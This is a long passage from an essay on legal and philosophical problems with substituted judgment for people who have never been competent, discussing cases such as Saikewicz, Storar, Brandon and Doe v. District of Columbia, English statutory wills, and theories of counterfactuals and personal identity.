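The court started from equality, holding that incompetent people have the same right as competent people to refuse treatment that could briefly prolong their lives, because both have human dignity. If the state always forced an incompetent patient to accept treatment that many rational people refuse, it would be treating him as worth less than them. This is the best-known defence of substituted judgment, that it respects the disabled person as a person. It is a good argument against a rule that doctors must always treat, but it helps less in deciding how anyone could exercise the right to choose for a man who had never made such a choice.

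The court said the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". The imagined competent Saikewicz therefore reasons like a typical adult, but knows he is choosing for a man who will go through the treatment without understanding it.

Without the qualification, the evidence pointed towards treatment, because most patients accepted chemotherapy and a typical 67-year-old with this leukaemia probably would have too. The court refused to decide by what most patients chose, because individual choices depend on individual circumstances. The circumstance it relied on was the fifth consideration, his inability to cooperate. Other patients take strength from knowing why they feel so ill, but Saikewicz would have lost his settled routine without knowing why, and staff might have had to hold him down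 while the drugs ran into a vein. The restraint would have added to his pain and fear, and might also have made it harder for his body to withstand the drugs.

This reasoning was humane, and it took Saikewicz's likely experience more seriously than comparing survival times alone would have. But the court described this consideration as unique to him, when almost anyone with a profound cognitive disability would fail to understand chemotherapy. The judge's six considerations include nothing that Saikewicz enjoyed or was attached to, so another resident of the same age, with the same illness and level of disability, would presumably have received the same answer.

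The sixth consideration, quality of life, was harder for the court. It firmly refused to treat a life without language or plans as worth less, although a counterpart with a typical mind might think such a life scarcely worth prolonging. The court called the judge's wording "perhaps ill-chosen" and read it as a reference to the pain and disorientation that chemotherapy would cause. That correction was sensible, but it meant that the judges were deciding which of the counterpart's reasons could count. The imagined Saikewicz could not refuse treatment because he hated the life he had, as a real patient may.

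### Was it his choice or his interests?

The guardian ad litem had argued from Saikewicz's best interests, and the probate judge had weighed the burdens of treatment against its benefits. The Supreme Judicial Court took the same considerations, reached the same result and described it as what Saikewicz himself would have chosen. Since only the description changed, it is fair to suspect that substituted judgment was the best-interests standard under another name.

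A defender of substituted judgment could reply that it and the best interests standard give different answers in other cases. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, and a father may give a kidney to his son at some risk to himself. For people who were once competent, the main advantage of substituted judgment over best interests is that a guardian can respect such values even where they conflict with the person's medical interests.

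The reply is of little use for someone like Saikewicz. A guardian can depart from his interests only by attributing to him a faith, a sense of duty or an attitude to death that could outweigh them. As far as anyone could tell, he had never shown any of these, so the guardian has only his interests to consider. Even in Strunk, which looks like a case of generosity, the decision depended on a finding that Jerry would be better off with his brother alive.

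As a safeguard, the Massachusetts court asked that in future cases the guardian ad litem present every reasonable argument for treatment, so that the judge would hear both sides. In Saikewicz's own case, the guardian ad litem and both attending physicians had recommended against treatment. The court also insisted that judges make these decisions, rather than leaving them to families, doctors and hospital ethics committees, as New Jersey's highest court had done in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state. Such a hearing can test the medical evidence quite well, but not the claim about what the patient would have chosen, because nobody has any evidence about that.

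### John Storar and the snow in summer

New York's highest court rejected the question altogether four years later. John Storar was 52, with a mental age of about 18 months, and had lived in a state facility since he was five. His mother Dorothy, a 77-year-old widow with no other children, visited him almost every day. His bladder cancer went into remission after radiation therapy and then returned. By the September 1980 hearing it had spread at least to his lungs, and most of the doctors expected him to live three to six months.

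The dispute was over blood transfusions. Storar was bleeding continuously and needed two units every eight to 15 days. The transfusions could not affect the cancer, but after each one he had more energy. He fed himself, showered, took walks, ran about, and stole cigarette butts and tried to eat them. His doctors feared that without transfusions he would become exhausted and eventually bleed to death.

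He plainly disliked the transfusions. Staff gave him a sedative about an hour beforehand. The clots in his urine became worse after a transfusion and upset him, and the trial court in *Matter of Storar* noted that he seemed to have made a "primitive connection" between the blood going in and the blood coming out. His mother, who was also his legal guardian, asked the facility to stop. She said that she only wanted him to be comfortable and believed he would want the transfusions to end. But she also said that nobody had explained what would happen if they did, and she was not sure whether he might die sooner.

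The trial court ruled for Storar's mother, finding that she was the person best placed to know what he would want. The New York Appellate Division agreed in *In re Storar* (1980), with one judge dissenting. The majority cited *Saikewicz* among the authorities for a right that courts must enforce.

Wachtler's (1981) opinion in *Eichner v. Dillon* reversed the lower courts, although Storar had died by then. Because Storar had never been competent, Wachtler considered it "unrealistic" to try to determine what he would want if he were. He borrowed a comparison from an expert witness, who had likened the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Imagining Storar as competent changes so much about him that no fact about the real Storar could settle what he would want.

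In the same opinion, the court decided the case of Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who was in a vegetative state after his heart stopped during a hernia operation. Fox had discussed the Quinlan case with his community in 1976 and said that he would not want such "extraordinary business" done for him. He repeated this a couple of months before he went into hospital. Because Fox had stated his wishes while competent, the court did not have to imagine what he would choose. It found the evidence clear and convincing, and approved the removal of his respirator.

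After rejecting the counterfactual, the court applied the law on infants to Storar because, Wachtler wrote, he was mentally an infant. Under that law, a parent may choose between reasonable treatments for a child but may not refuse all treatment for a condition that threatens the child's life. One expert had compared the transfusions to food because they could not cure the cancer but would prevent death from another cause. The court thought Storar's dislike of them was what one would expect of someone with an infant's mind, and gave it no weight against his life.

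Judge Jones, who dissented in part, cited trial court findings that weighed against continuing the transfusions. The court had found that staff had recently had to tie Storar's arm down to stop him pulling out the needle, that he seldom left his room any more, and that stopping the transfusions would not add to his pain. It had also found that he had two to six months to live whether or not they continued, though Jones called that finding ambiguous. Jones saw no legal ground for overturning the decision of the courts that had weighed this evidence.

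Neither side needed to imagine an unimpaired Storar to make its case. Mrs Storar believed that her son would want to stop the transfusions because he obviously hated them and tried to avoid them. She was interpreting his present reactions, much as Ana's carers do when Ana pulls away from a stranger. Her uncertainty about what would happen after the transfusions stopped weakens her judgement of the whole trade-off, but not her evidence about what he disliked. Wachtler was right that nobody could know what a competent Storar would choose, but that doesn't justify giving so little weight to what the actual man was trying to avoid.

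The two states reached opposite results for two men with incurable cancer, and the medical facts may explain this better than the legal theories do. Chemotherapy would have made Saikewicz much sicker with uncertain benefit, while transfusions let Storar resume most of his usual activities. A judge who considered only what was good for each man could reasonably have refused treatment in Massachusetts and ordered it in New York.

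### Brandon's imagined approval

In both of those cases, people used a patient's supposed choice to justify leaving him alone, but in *Guardianship of Brandon*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1997, people had used the patient's supposed choice to justify hurting him.

In November 1990, Brandon was 12 and lived at the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential school in Canton, Massachusetts. The school used aversive therapy, which discourages behaviour by following it with something unpleasant. According to Skinner, Brandon was profoundly intellectually disabled and had autism, a seizure disorder and tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease. He vomited and brought food back up so persistently that he needed hospital treatment, and his life was in danger.

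The school wanted to use a device it made, the Graduated Electronic Decelerator. The student wears a receiver that sends an electric current through the skin when a member of staff operates a transmitter. A later treatment plan for another student lists an average intensity of 15.25 milliamperes and a duration of between 0.2 and two seconds. The county probate court authorised the shocks for Brandon on the ground that he would have approved of them if competent.

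The judge used this reasoning because a settlement agreement required the school to obtain a substituted judgment before it used aversive treatment on anyone. Skinner describes the agreement by citing the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1997). The requirement was presumably meant to protect students by making the school get a judge's approval before using the device on them.

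It is unclear whether the court imagined the competent Brandon as a typical 12-year-old or as an adult. Massachusetts does allow some minors to consent to treatment. *Medical Treatment Decisions for Children in DCF Custody*, a guide to the state's law, summarizes a 1977 decision that a minor who is capable of informed consent may sometimes agree to treatment without his parents' knowledge. But few people would let an ordinary 12-year-old make the final decision about months of electric shocks. If the court had an adult in mind, it was imagining Brandon as older as well as competent.

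A competent Brandon of any age might also lack the behaviour that the shocks were meant to stop. The Saikewicz formula handles this by having the competent Brandon take the real boy's condition into account. He then decides that a boy who can't understand the reason for the shocks should have them. That puts him in the position of a guardian, and nobody calls a guardian's approval of a painful treatment the child's consent.

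The shocks may still have been defensible. A court applying best interests could have authorised them if Brandon's life was in danger and nothing gentler had worked. It would then have had to state and defend its own judgment that electric shocks were good for this child. Finding that Brandon would have approved makes the court's decision look like his. The fiction also sets no limit on what a court can approve, because a counterpart with no known values can be said to accept pain as easily as to refuse it. Under Yudkowsky's suggestion that remote extrapolations should have more power to forbid than to require, the courts could have used Saikewicz's counterpart as they did, but not Brandon's.

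Skinner argues that Massachusetts had reached a balance between the doctrine's usefulness and the danger of abuse, and that the 1997 decision on Brandon upset it. The danger had grown as courts applied the doctrine to more kinds of cases, which by then included sterilisation, antipsychotic drugs, organ donation and aversive therapy. Skinner does not conclude, however, that courts should have abandoned the doctrine.

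### Three women in Washington

In 2007, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia went further than New York's court had. Three women who had lived for years in the District's facilities for people with intellectual disabilities sued because officials had authorised operations on them without considering their wishes. According to the case note for psychiatrists, the operations were an abortion in 1978, another in 1984, and surgery in 1994 to correct an eye that turned outwards. The women also represented others in the District's care who had never been competent to make medical decisions.

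In 2005 a trial judge ruled for them, reasoning that a legally incompetent person may still be able to express a preference about treatment. He ordered the District to make documented efforts to find out each patient's wishes before consenting to elective surgery. Officials could use the best-interests standard only if those wishes remained unknown, and then they had to consider all the circumstances.

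Kavanaugh's (2007) opinion in *Doe v. District of Columbia* overturned this order. Under the District's law, decisions for an incompetent patient must follow the patient's known wishes if these can be ascertained, and otherwise the patient's best interests. Kavanaugh reasoned that people who have never been able to make an informed choice have no ascertainable "true wishes" about surgery, so best interests applied. He found that the Constitution does not require accepting such patients' wishes, and added that doing so "does not make logical sense" and could harm or even kill them by depriving them of essential care.

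The decision left in place a 2003 policy that included some protections. Two physicians had to certify that an operation was clinically indicated, and staff had to try to explain it to the patient at a level he or she could follow. Officials could consent only if no guardian, relative or close friend was available. By then, the District's code also barred them from authorising an abortion or a sterilisation without a court order. But nothing required anyone to consider how the patient responded to the explanation.

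The Bazelon Center (2018), a disability-rights legal organisation, made this point when Kavanaugh's record came under scrutiny. The women had asked for officials to consider their wishes. They had not disputed that they lacked capacity, and had not claimed that officials must always do what they wanted. A second Bazelon Center (2018) paper adds that a District official had testified that at least one of the women could make her wishes known.

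The criticism is sound because the case involved two kinds of wish. The District correctly argued that there was no information about what the women would want if they were not incapacitated, and that is a good reason not to invent an unimpaired version of them. But a woman who cries and backs away from the operating room has a wish now, and officials can weigh it without treating it as an informed refusal. Kavanaugh's warning about deadly results applies to a rule that officials must obey such wishes, but it has much less force against a rule that they must consider them.

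The legal test for incapacity makes the problem worse. Under the District's code, doctors could certify someone as incapacitated for being unable to communicate a decision, "even if capable of making it". So the people whose true wishes the court held to be unknowable could include some who understood more than they could express.

The 2007 ruling left the women's individual claims for damages undecided. In *Jane Doe I v. District of Columbia* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia partly granted and partly denied each side's request for judgment without a trial.

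### What the formula was good for, and what replaced it

The Saikewicz formula's main strength is that it makes judges look at the individual patient. The Massachusetts court considered how a frightened man would experience weeks of treatment he could not understand. The New York trial judge recorded what Storar seemed to think of the blood. The courts that rejected the formula gave their patients' reactions little or no weight.

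But the formula does not reliably direct judges' attention to the individual. In the Strunk case, the court used it and ended up considering a reasonable person in Jerry's situation, and Eldon had used it to avoid asking what Hinde himself had wanted. Judges can also attend to the individual without the formula. The trial judge in Washington required officials to ask about patients' wishes and then, if necessary, to assess their best interests in light of all the circumstances. That order would have directed attention to each woman without requiring anyone to imagine her with a different mind.

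By 1991, the best-interests standard already had "wide support" for patients who had never been competent, according to the legal scholar John Robertson, whom Kavanaugh quotes. Kavanaugh also cites a 2003 California appeal court ruling that a test based on a patient's presumed wishes was inappropriate for people who had never been competent. The District of Columbia's own courts had applied best interests to a never-competent child in 1999. New York's decision on Storar took a similar approach, though its comparison of Storar with infants left less room for refusing treatment than best interests normally would.

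Kavanaugh wrote that he knew of no state that applied the rule the three women wanted, a duty to consider the wishes of never-competent patients. His remark does not establish that every state had adopted the best-interests standard, and Massachusetts had not done so consistently. Its highest court acknowledged in 1992 that asking what a never-competent person would have wanted was a "legal fiction", but the state's courts were still using substituted judgment when they dealt with Brandon.

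If Ana had lived in one of Washington's facilities in 2007 with no family or friends to speak for her, officials could have approved her painful treatment once two doctors had certified it and staff had tried to explain it to her. In Massachusetts ten years earlier, a judge might first have had to find that she would have chosen the treatment.

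## Does the question of what the unimpaired person would want have an answer?

That finding can be correct only if there is a fact about what Ana would have chosen. There could be such a fact even if the evidence for it is poor, and judges often have to make findings on poor evidence. But a finding can also fail because there is no such fact. Suppose a coin stayed in a drawer all day, and a witness swears that it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it at noon. Examining the coin more closely would not support his claim, because the toss could have gone either way.

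### How to evaluate a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Philosophers usually evaluate one by looking at the nearest situations in which its condition holds, meaning those that otherwise differ as little as possible from what actually happened. One counterfactual is that if Ana's carer had missed her bus, she would have been late for work. In the nearest situations in which the carer misses it, the next bus still comes 20 minutes later and she still has no car. She is late in all of them, so the claim is true. Situations in which she has a car don't count, because they differ more from what actually happened.

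Sometimes the hypothetical situations closest to reality have different outcomes. The composer Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would they both have been French or both Italian? Either change seems equally small, and further research into their lives would not settle the question. Philosophers dispute whether the claim that both would have been French is false or neither true nor false, but on both views it isn't true.

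The question of what would have happened if someone had missed a bus has an answer because the change is small and the facts that stay the same determine what follows. Giving someone typical cognition is a much larger change, and a modeller has to decide when in the person's life it happens before working out what would follow.

### Typical from birth, or typical from today

Suppose first that Ana had typical cognition from birth. This requires only a small initial change, such as one gene without a mutation or a better supply of oxygen during delivery, but almost everything afterwards is different. She learns a language, goes to another school, and makes friends whom the actual Ana never met. By 30 she may have a daughter, or have taken up or abandoned her grandmother's religion. One version of her would accept a very painful treatment for another year with her daughter. Another, who nursed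 her father through cancer, would refuse the same treatment. Both lives could follow from the same small change, and nothing about the actual Ana makes one a closer counterfactual than the other. This version keeps her parents, nearly all her genes, and her date and place of birth, but need not keep her love of water or anything else she now enjoys.

Suppose instead that Ana acquires typical cognition today. She keeps her illness and the 30 years she has lived, including the baths, the music, the people who look after her and her fear of strangers' hands. If she woke up with only a new ability to learn, she still couldn't answer her doctors. The modeller would have to add a language, some understanding of death and probability, and an attitude to how much pain a year of life is worth. Other people acquire these during childhood from particular parents, teachers and friends. Ana's past doesn't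 determine what she would have acquired, so the modeller has to choose. The modeller could instead imagine her learning it all over the next ten years, but she could learn just as many different things in those years as in the missing childhood.

The usual way of evaluating counterfactuals does not clearly favour either version. On one influential ranking, the nearest situations are those that avoid large violations of the laws of nature, and preserving history comes second. An adult mind appearing overnight would be an enormous violation, so this ranking favours typical cognition from birth, which keeps the least of Ana as she is now. Someone who mainly wants to respect her present tastes therefore has a good reason to prefer the version in which she acquires typical cognition today. (Whether either imagined woman would still be Ana is a separate question.) The choice can also affect the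 answer, because a woman who acquired typical cognition today would remember how frightening it is when a stranger holds her down and might therefore refuse the treatment, while a woman with typical cognition from birth might never have felt that fear.

### A brief interval of sanity

English judges chose the second version when they dealt with the property of people who could not manage it. The Mental Health Act 1959 allowed a court to provide for anyone for whom a patient "might be expected to provide if he were not mentally disordered". Lewison (2009), in *In the matter of P*, traced how judges had interpreted this wording and the practice before the Act.

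Before 1926, judges would make a voluntary payment from a patient's income only if he would undoubtedly have made it himself, unless he was "a very oddly constituted person". Typical examples were subscriptions to local charities, which any sane landowner would have paid, and the cost of educating his heir. Whatever its other faults, this limit was a sensible way to handle uncertainty about what the patient would have wanted, because a court could act only where almost every sane version of him would have done the same thing. Almost every version of Ana would want her nurses to relieve her pain. But they would disagree about a painful treatment that might prolong her life, so a judge following the old practice could not have said whether she would want it.

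The 1959 Act required judges to go further. In *Re L (WJG)*, reported in 1966, Mr Justice Cross considered a settlement of property for a patient who had no friends, lived at the state's expense and had no prospect of marrying. Cross assumed that the patient, otherwise unchanged, became sane for long enough "to review the situation" and knew that he would soon be as he was before. If Cross had imagined him as sane for his whole life, he might have had to imagine a wife and children with claims on the money.

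Parliament gave the court power to make wills for patients in 1969, and Megarry (1981) extended Cross's approach to these wills in *In re D. (J.)*, reported in 1982. He set out five principles. The court assumes that the patient has a brief lucid interval when the will is made. During it, she knows her whole past and knows that she will relapse as soon as she has signed. The court must consider the actual patient, including her strong affections and dislikes, unless these are "beyond reason". It assumes that a competent solicitor advises her. Finally, it assumes that she takes a broad view of who deserves her money, without calculating each claim precisely.

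These principles work reasonably well for a woman who lost her capacity at 70. Under the third, the court considers what she was like before then, when she may have quarrelled with a brother or supported a political cause. Lucidity would restore a mind she once had, so there is a good chance that she would make the same will in each of the nearest situations where she is lucid. The court also imagines her deciding with knowledge of her actual condition, much as the Massachusetts court imagined a competent Joseph Saikewicz who knew that he was incompetent.

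### The woman with no recorded preferences

*Re C*, a case reported in 1992, concerned a woman who had never had capacity. According to *Re P All Change For Statutory Wills* (2012), a note by the law firm Russell-Cooke, she had lived in a hospital since she was ten, and her relatives seem not to have known that she existed. Apart from staff and other patients, she saw only a volunteer who took her out for drives.

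Mr Justice Hoffmann confirmed that, for the sole purpose of making a gift or a will, he could assume that she had full mental capacity and understood her situation. In other respects he had to take her as she was. He then found that the record of her individual preferences and personality was blank. Imagining her lucid did not help, because knowing the facts of her life would not determine how she felt about them. She might be grateful to the hospital that had housed her, or angry that she had spent her life there. She might feel she owed nothing to relatives who had never visited, or be delighted to learn she had any.

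Hoffmann treated her as "a normal decent person" who would have followed the moral standards of her time. He argued that no less should be assumed of anyone unless there is evidence to the contrary. The estate went partly to her family, partly to the hospital and partly to charities.

The assumption was generous to her, and the division was probably as good as any. But the assumption was not based on evidence about her, since Hoffmann would have had to assume the same about any patient with an equally blank record. It also doesn't settle how much each beneficiary should get, because decent people leave their money in very different ways. And it fits badly with the rule that only her capacity could change. People learn contemporary standards of morality by growing up among others who hold them, and this woman had grown up in a hospital. To make her a normal decent person, the court had to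 give her some of the results of a normal upbringing, which belong to the version in which she had typical cognition from birth.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which came into force in October 2007, ended this practice. Lewison, considering a will for a man with an inherited estate, held that the earlier principles depended on the old Acts' instruction to do what the patient would have done. The new Act has no such instruction and requires a decision in the person's best interests. The decision-maker must still consider, "so far as is reasonably ascertainable", what the person wants and feels, or used to, and which of his values would probably have shaped the choice had he been able to make it. Where there is no evidence of such values, the court can rely on other considerations without attributing any values to him, which Hoffmann could not do.

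Wills remained difficult after the change because a will takes effect after death, when it is hard to see how anything can still be in the person's interests. Lewison's solution, as Russell-Cooke summarises it, was that people may remember the person as having done "the right thing". This brings back something close to the normal decent person, but as a view about what is good for someone instead of a claim about what she would have chosen. Later judges were cautious about this reasoning. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Re Peter Jones*, the court in *Re M* (2009) declined to use it to justify a legacy to the only person who had kept up a relationship with M. Harding (2015), in *The Rise of Statutory Wills and the Limits of Best Interests Decision-Making*, argues that the legal justification for these wills needs reconsidering because of the limits of best interests in matters of inheritance.

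### Using a community's values

The psychiatrist and bioethicist Jacob Appel proposes a more specific way to decide what such a patient would want. In *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making*, he reports that many American states consider it "a bridge too far" to ask what a patient with an IQ of 20 might choose if she had an IQ of 120. In *Substituted judgment for the never-capacitated* (2022), he argues that this rejection is too broad. He considers substituted judgment acceptable when the patient belongs to a distinctive religious or cultural community, the community has clear medical values, and the patient has an appropriate surrogate.

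Each of these elements reduces the number of choices a modeller must make. Suppose Ana's parents, brothers and grandparents are all Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood transfusions. With typical cognition from birth, she would very likely have grown up among Witnesses, and it is at least plausible that she would refuse blood at 30. A surrogate who knows the community well can say what it teaches. This is a better basis than the normal decent person because it uses a fact about Ana's own family.

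This still supports only a probable answer. Some people who grow up in strict religious communities leave them, and Ana's family cannot tell whether she would have left. The proposal also depends on imagining that she had typical cognition from birth. If she acquired it today, she would know that her family held these beliefs, but she would have no faith of her own to apply.

Children raise another problem. Appel accepts that best interests may be the right standard for every paediatric case. So doctors could give blood to Ana's five-year-old niece despite the family's beliefs, but might have to withhold it from Ana, though neither has ever chosen the faith. One could reply that doctors should keep the niece alive so that she can choose later. That explains why she should have the blood, but does not justify withholding it from Ana.

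An English case from 2017 allows a partial test, because the patient's situation closely resembled the one Appel describes. *The Islamic faith and best interests* (Two and Curtice, 2019) reviews the judgment. IH was a 39-year-old man with a profound learning disability who had lived with his devout Sunni Muslim family until he was 35. At home he joined in daily prayers as far as he could. His father asked for carers to remove his pubic and underarm hair, as Muslim custom recommends, and said IH would have chosen this if he had had capacity. The court also had to decide whether IH should fast during Ramadan.

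The judge readily agreed with the father that a capable IH would probably have observed the custom of hair removal, since it was normal in his home and community, but he gave this "little weight" and decided against the procedure. An expert on Islamic law had explained that people who lack legal competence are exempt from many of the faith's rituals because they are considered to be in a heightened spiritual state already. The procedure was also likely to distress IH, who was prone to kick and bite his carers when agitated. The decision about fasting was easier. A capable IH would surely have fasted with the rest of his family, but they had never expected the actual IH to fast, and he could not have understood why nobody was feeding him.

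So a community may have clear values about what competent members should do and different values about members like IH. Appel's test could allow for this if the surrogate had to report what the community teaches about people who have never had capacity. In IH's case, the test would then have given the same answer as the judge. But the surrogate would be reporting how Muslims think a man with IH's disability should be treated, and would not need to imagine him without it.

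The case is an imperfect test because English law applies a best interests standard, which the Supreme Court held in 2013 should contain "a strong element of 'substituted judgement'" but need not follow it. A custom about body hair is also much less important than a belief about blood. Appel claims only that a community's values "may prove helpful" and that judges should not dismiss them in every case. The evidence supports this modest claim. A family's religion is a relevant fact about the life a person leads, even if it cannot establish what she would have believed.

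### Incoherent, unknown or undetermined

Some philosophers think that asking what a never-competent person would choose can be incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, a person who cannot make a medical decision may still have the "starting points" for one. For example, a woman with a mild disability may care deeply about painting or dancing, and a surrogate can work out which treatment would let her continue. But for infants and people with more severe brain damage, who lack these starting points, the entry concludes that reconstructing the individual's own point of view "does not even coherently apply".

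Andersson and Johansson reject this conclusion in *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*. They attribute a similar one to the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, but report finding no argument for it in their work. Even if nobody can know what a patient would have preferred, it may still make sense to say she would have preferred something.

Andersson and Johansson begin their positive argument with unconscious patients. Nearly everyone accepts that doctors can act for or against the interests of a woman in a temporary coma, although she currently wants nothing. They ask how that is possible. One traditional answer is that she keeps the interests she had before, but they find this puzzling, and it would not cover someone who has never been conscious. They prefer an explanation based on the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins's Nonalienness Principle, under which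 something can be intrinsically good for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. Hawkins also requires that the person actually experience it at some point.

On this account, the woman's interests while unconscious depend on how she would respond if she were awake. Andersson and Johansson argue that the same can be true of choices. Some interests concern how one's life goes as a whole, and anyone capable of having those can reflect on her life and so make choices about it. If it makes sense to credit an unconscious woman with such interests because of what she would be like when awake, it makes equal sense to credit her with choices, which they call dispositional choices. Neither claim depends on her having been conscious before. A premature baby would choose not to be touched in a degrading way if she could choose, and will agree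 with that choice once she is older and learns about it. Earlier preferences help others work out what a patient would choose, but she can have a dispositional choice without them. Substituted judgment is therefore as coherent as best interests when applied to patients who have never been conscious.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a choice must have a history, but it does not extend to Ana, for reasons the paper partly acknowledges. The paper limits the argument to patients who will become conscious, and its never-competent patients will later develop the capacity to decide. The limit is there to avoid the question of what a mouse or a fork would choose if it could. Unlike the baby, Ana will never be able to say whether her parents chose well.

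Ana is also awake, unlike the patient in their comparison. An unconscious patient's interests are already hypothetical, they argue, so someone who accepts those interests has little reason to object to hypothetical choices. Ana's interests in warm water and in avoiding pain are not hypothetical, because her carers can see her respond to both. A person can therefore judge Ana's best interests without accepting any claim about her dispositional choices. Her positive responses also do not imply that she could reflect on her life as a whole, so the step from interests to choices fails in her case.

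A further difficulty remains even for the patients the argument covers. Andersson and Johansson distinguish a question that makes no sense from one whose answer nobody can know. The question about Bizet and Verdi is of a third kind, because it makes sense and nobody is ignorant of anything relevant, but the facts do not favour one answer. The question of what Ana's counterpart would want on a complex matter seems best described in the same way. The expert in John Storar's case who made the comparison with snow in summer was right if he meant that no fact about Storar could settle the question, but probably too severe if he meant that it was nonsense.

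Andersson and Johansson also defend the question on practical grounds. They think picturing a patient as someone who chooses may remind surrogates to put her perspective ahead of their own, though they accept that this needs empirical evidence. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* suggests that families might gain something from struggling with the question together even after they "abandon the fiction of accuracy". That may well be true in clinical care, but it gives a judge no reason to record the answer as what the patient would have chosen.

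### A vote on a swimming pool

If no answer is correct, a defender of the unimpaired counterpart might still prefer an arbitrary answer to none, because it at least gives Ana a vote. But such a vote may make little difference. In an invented example, a village of 100 people is deciding whether to build a heated pool. Ninety-five of them have typical cognition, and 57 of these, or 60 per cent, want the pool. The other five have profound congenital cognitive disabilities. A modeller who knows nothing about what their unimpaired counterparts would think of the pool bases them on the other villagers, which gives three in favour and two against. The total is now 60 out of 100, the same percentage as if the village had left the five out.

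Now suppose all five love warm water, as Ana does, and would use the pool every week. If the village counts their actual interests instead of their counterparts' opinions, all five count in favour and the total rises to 62 per cent.

In general, let *p* be the share of typical voters who want something, *q* the share of the counterparts who want it, and *f* the counterparts' share of the whole population. The total in favour is then

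(1 − *f*)*p* + *fq* = *p* + *f*(*q* − *p*).

The second term is the difference that the counterparts make. In the village, *f* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.6. When *q* is also 0.6, the term is zero. Counting the five people's actual interests makes *q* equal to 1, and the term then adds two percentage points.

Everything depends on the assumption that *q* equals *p*, or in other words that the counterparts want things in the same proportions as everyone else. This is the natural assumption for a modeller who has no information about the individuals. (If the modeller copied five villagers at random, a split of exactly three to two would occur only about 35 per cent of the time, but the average over many attempts would still be three in favour.)

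The assumption fails if the modeller carries over something from the actual people. Counterparts who kept the five people's love of water might all vote for the pool, and the total would be 62 per cent again. The added cognition would have contributed nothing to that result, because the five already loved water. The assumption also fails if the modeller bases the counterparts on a smaller group, as Appel's proposal would. If all five came from families whose religion forbids mixed bathing, their counterparts might all vote against, and support would fall to 57 per cent even though the five people would love the pool. It could also fail if the counterparts voted as Cross's patient did, knowing that they were about to return to their actual lives. They would then have a strong reason to vote for whatever would improve those lives.

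Counterparts modelled on the average villager would split three to two whether the five people they stood for loved water or were terrified of it. Adding five typical villagers chosen at random would not be expected to change the percentage either, but their votes would still matter, because the percentage would change if those five turned out to be keen swimmers.

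## Would the unimpaired person be the same person?

Even a counterpart with firm views about painful treatment would be little help to Ana's carers if she were somebody else. They could find out exactly what Ana's sister would choose, and it would still be the sister's choice. The objection that the counterpart is no closer to Ana than a sister has three steps:

1. What the counterpart would want is what Ana would want only if the counterpart would be Ana.
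2. A woman with typical cognition would not be Ana.
3. So what the counterpart would want is not what Ana would want.

If the first two claims are true, the third follows. A judge who says that Ana would have chosen the treatment can hardly deny that the counterpart must be Ana. Somebody else might give good advice about her, but a judge who followed it would not be following Ana's choice. Whether a woman with typical cognition would be Ana depends on what "be" means.

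Numerical identity is being the same individual. A woman who comes home after 20 years in prison is numerically the same woman who went in, and she still owns her house. If her brother says she isn't the same person any more, he means that her practical identity has changed. Practical identity is the character, relationships and concerns that make a person's life recognisably theirs. The claim that someone would be a different person without a disability, which the writer Jim Sinclair has made about autism, can be about either kind of identity.

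In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, Marya Schechtman describes a dispute about personal identity. John Locke asked what it takes for a rational, moral agent to continue to exist, and his answer was sameness of consciousness. Eric Olson and David DeGrazia replied that Locke's question isn't about identity. If they are right, someone could establish that the unimpaired person would be the same person as the disabled one and still not know whether the unimpaired person's concerns are also the disabled person's.

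Philosophers also discuss narrative identity, which *Personal Identity Theory* describes as a person's self-conception, or the story she tells about herself. As far as anyone knows, Ana has no such story. She does have a practical identity, because her love of water, her music and her attachment to the people who look after her make her life recognisably hers.

### Four theories and two counterparts

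If the counterpart acquires typical cognition today, the question is whether Ana could survive that change, which concerns identity over time. A counterpart who was typical from birth raises a question about possible histories, namely whether Ana could have existed without ever having the disability. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’* (2015), warns against confusing these questions. A typical adult can certainly survive an injury that leaves her with a severe cognitive disability, but it doesn't follow that she could have come into existence in a body without the genes for a typical brain.

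Olson's theory is the most favourable to the counterpart. He thinks a human being is a living organism, which continues to exist as long as its life processes do. Ana could acquire any amount of cognition without her heart or metabolism stopping, so the woman with typical cognition would be Ana. We can also easily suppose that the same organism could have developed differently from the start. McMahan rejects Olson's theory but allows that a human organism that formed without certain genes for brain growth might have existed with them.

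McMahan rejects the view that each of us is an organism because in some cases the person and the organism seem to be distinct. Conjoined twins with two heads and one body seem to be two people who share an organism. If surgeons transplanted a woman's cerebrum into another body, many people would think she had moved with it. He concludes that each of us is an embodied mind, which exists only as long as it has the capacity for consciousness.

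Ana is conscious, so she is an individual of this kind, and under McMahan's theory she could change a great deal and remain the same individual. He imagines giving a dog genes that make new brain tissue grow, so that its abilities increase noticeably every month. After several years the dog could be a person, meaning someone self-conscious and at least minimally rational, and it would still be the same individual. If a dog could survive this change, Ana could survive it too.

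McMahan denies that someone whose cognitive disability is genetic could have been typical from the start. He thinks no typical adult could have begun life without certain genes that guided his brain's development. He also holds that a severely disabled adult could have been a person only if she was conscious while she still had the potential to become one. He believes that in most cases the brain loses the physical basis for that potential before consciousness begins.

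McMahan offers little argument for the claim about genes. He suggests that anyone who finds it counterintuitive may be thinking of identity over time. Shelly Kagan, whom he is criticising, doubts that a small genetic change would have prevented the same individual from existing. This doubt is reasonable where one faulty gene caused the disability and the rest of the genome would have been the same. It is weaker where the condition stops much of the brain from forming, because the typical brain would then have had little in common with the actual one.

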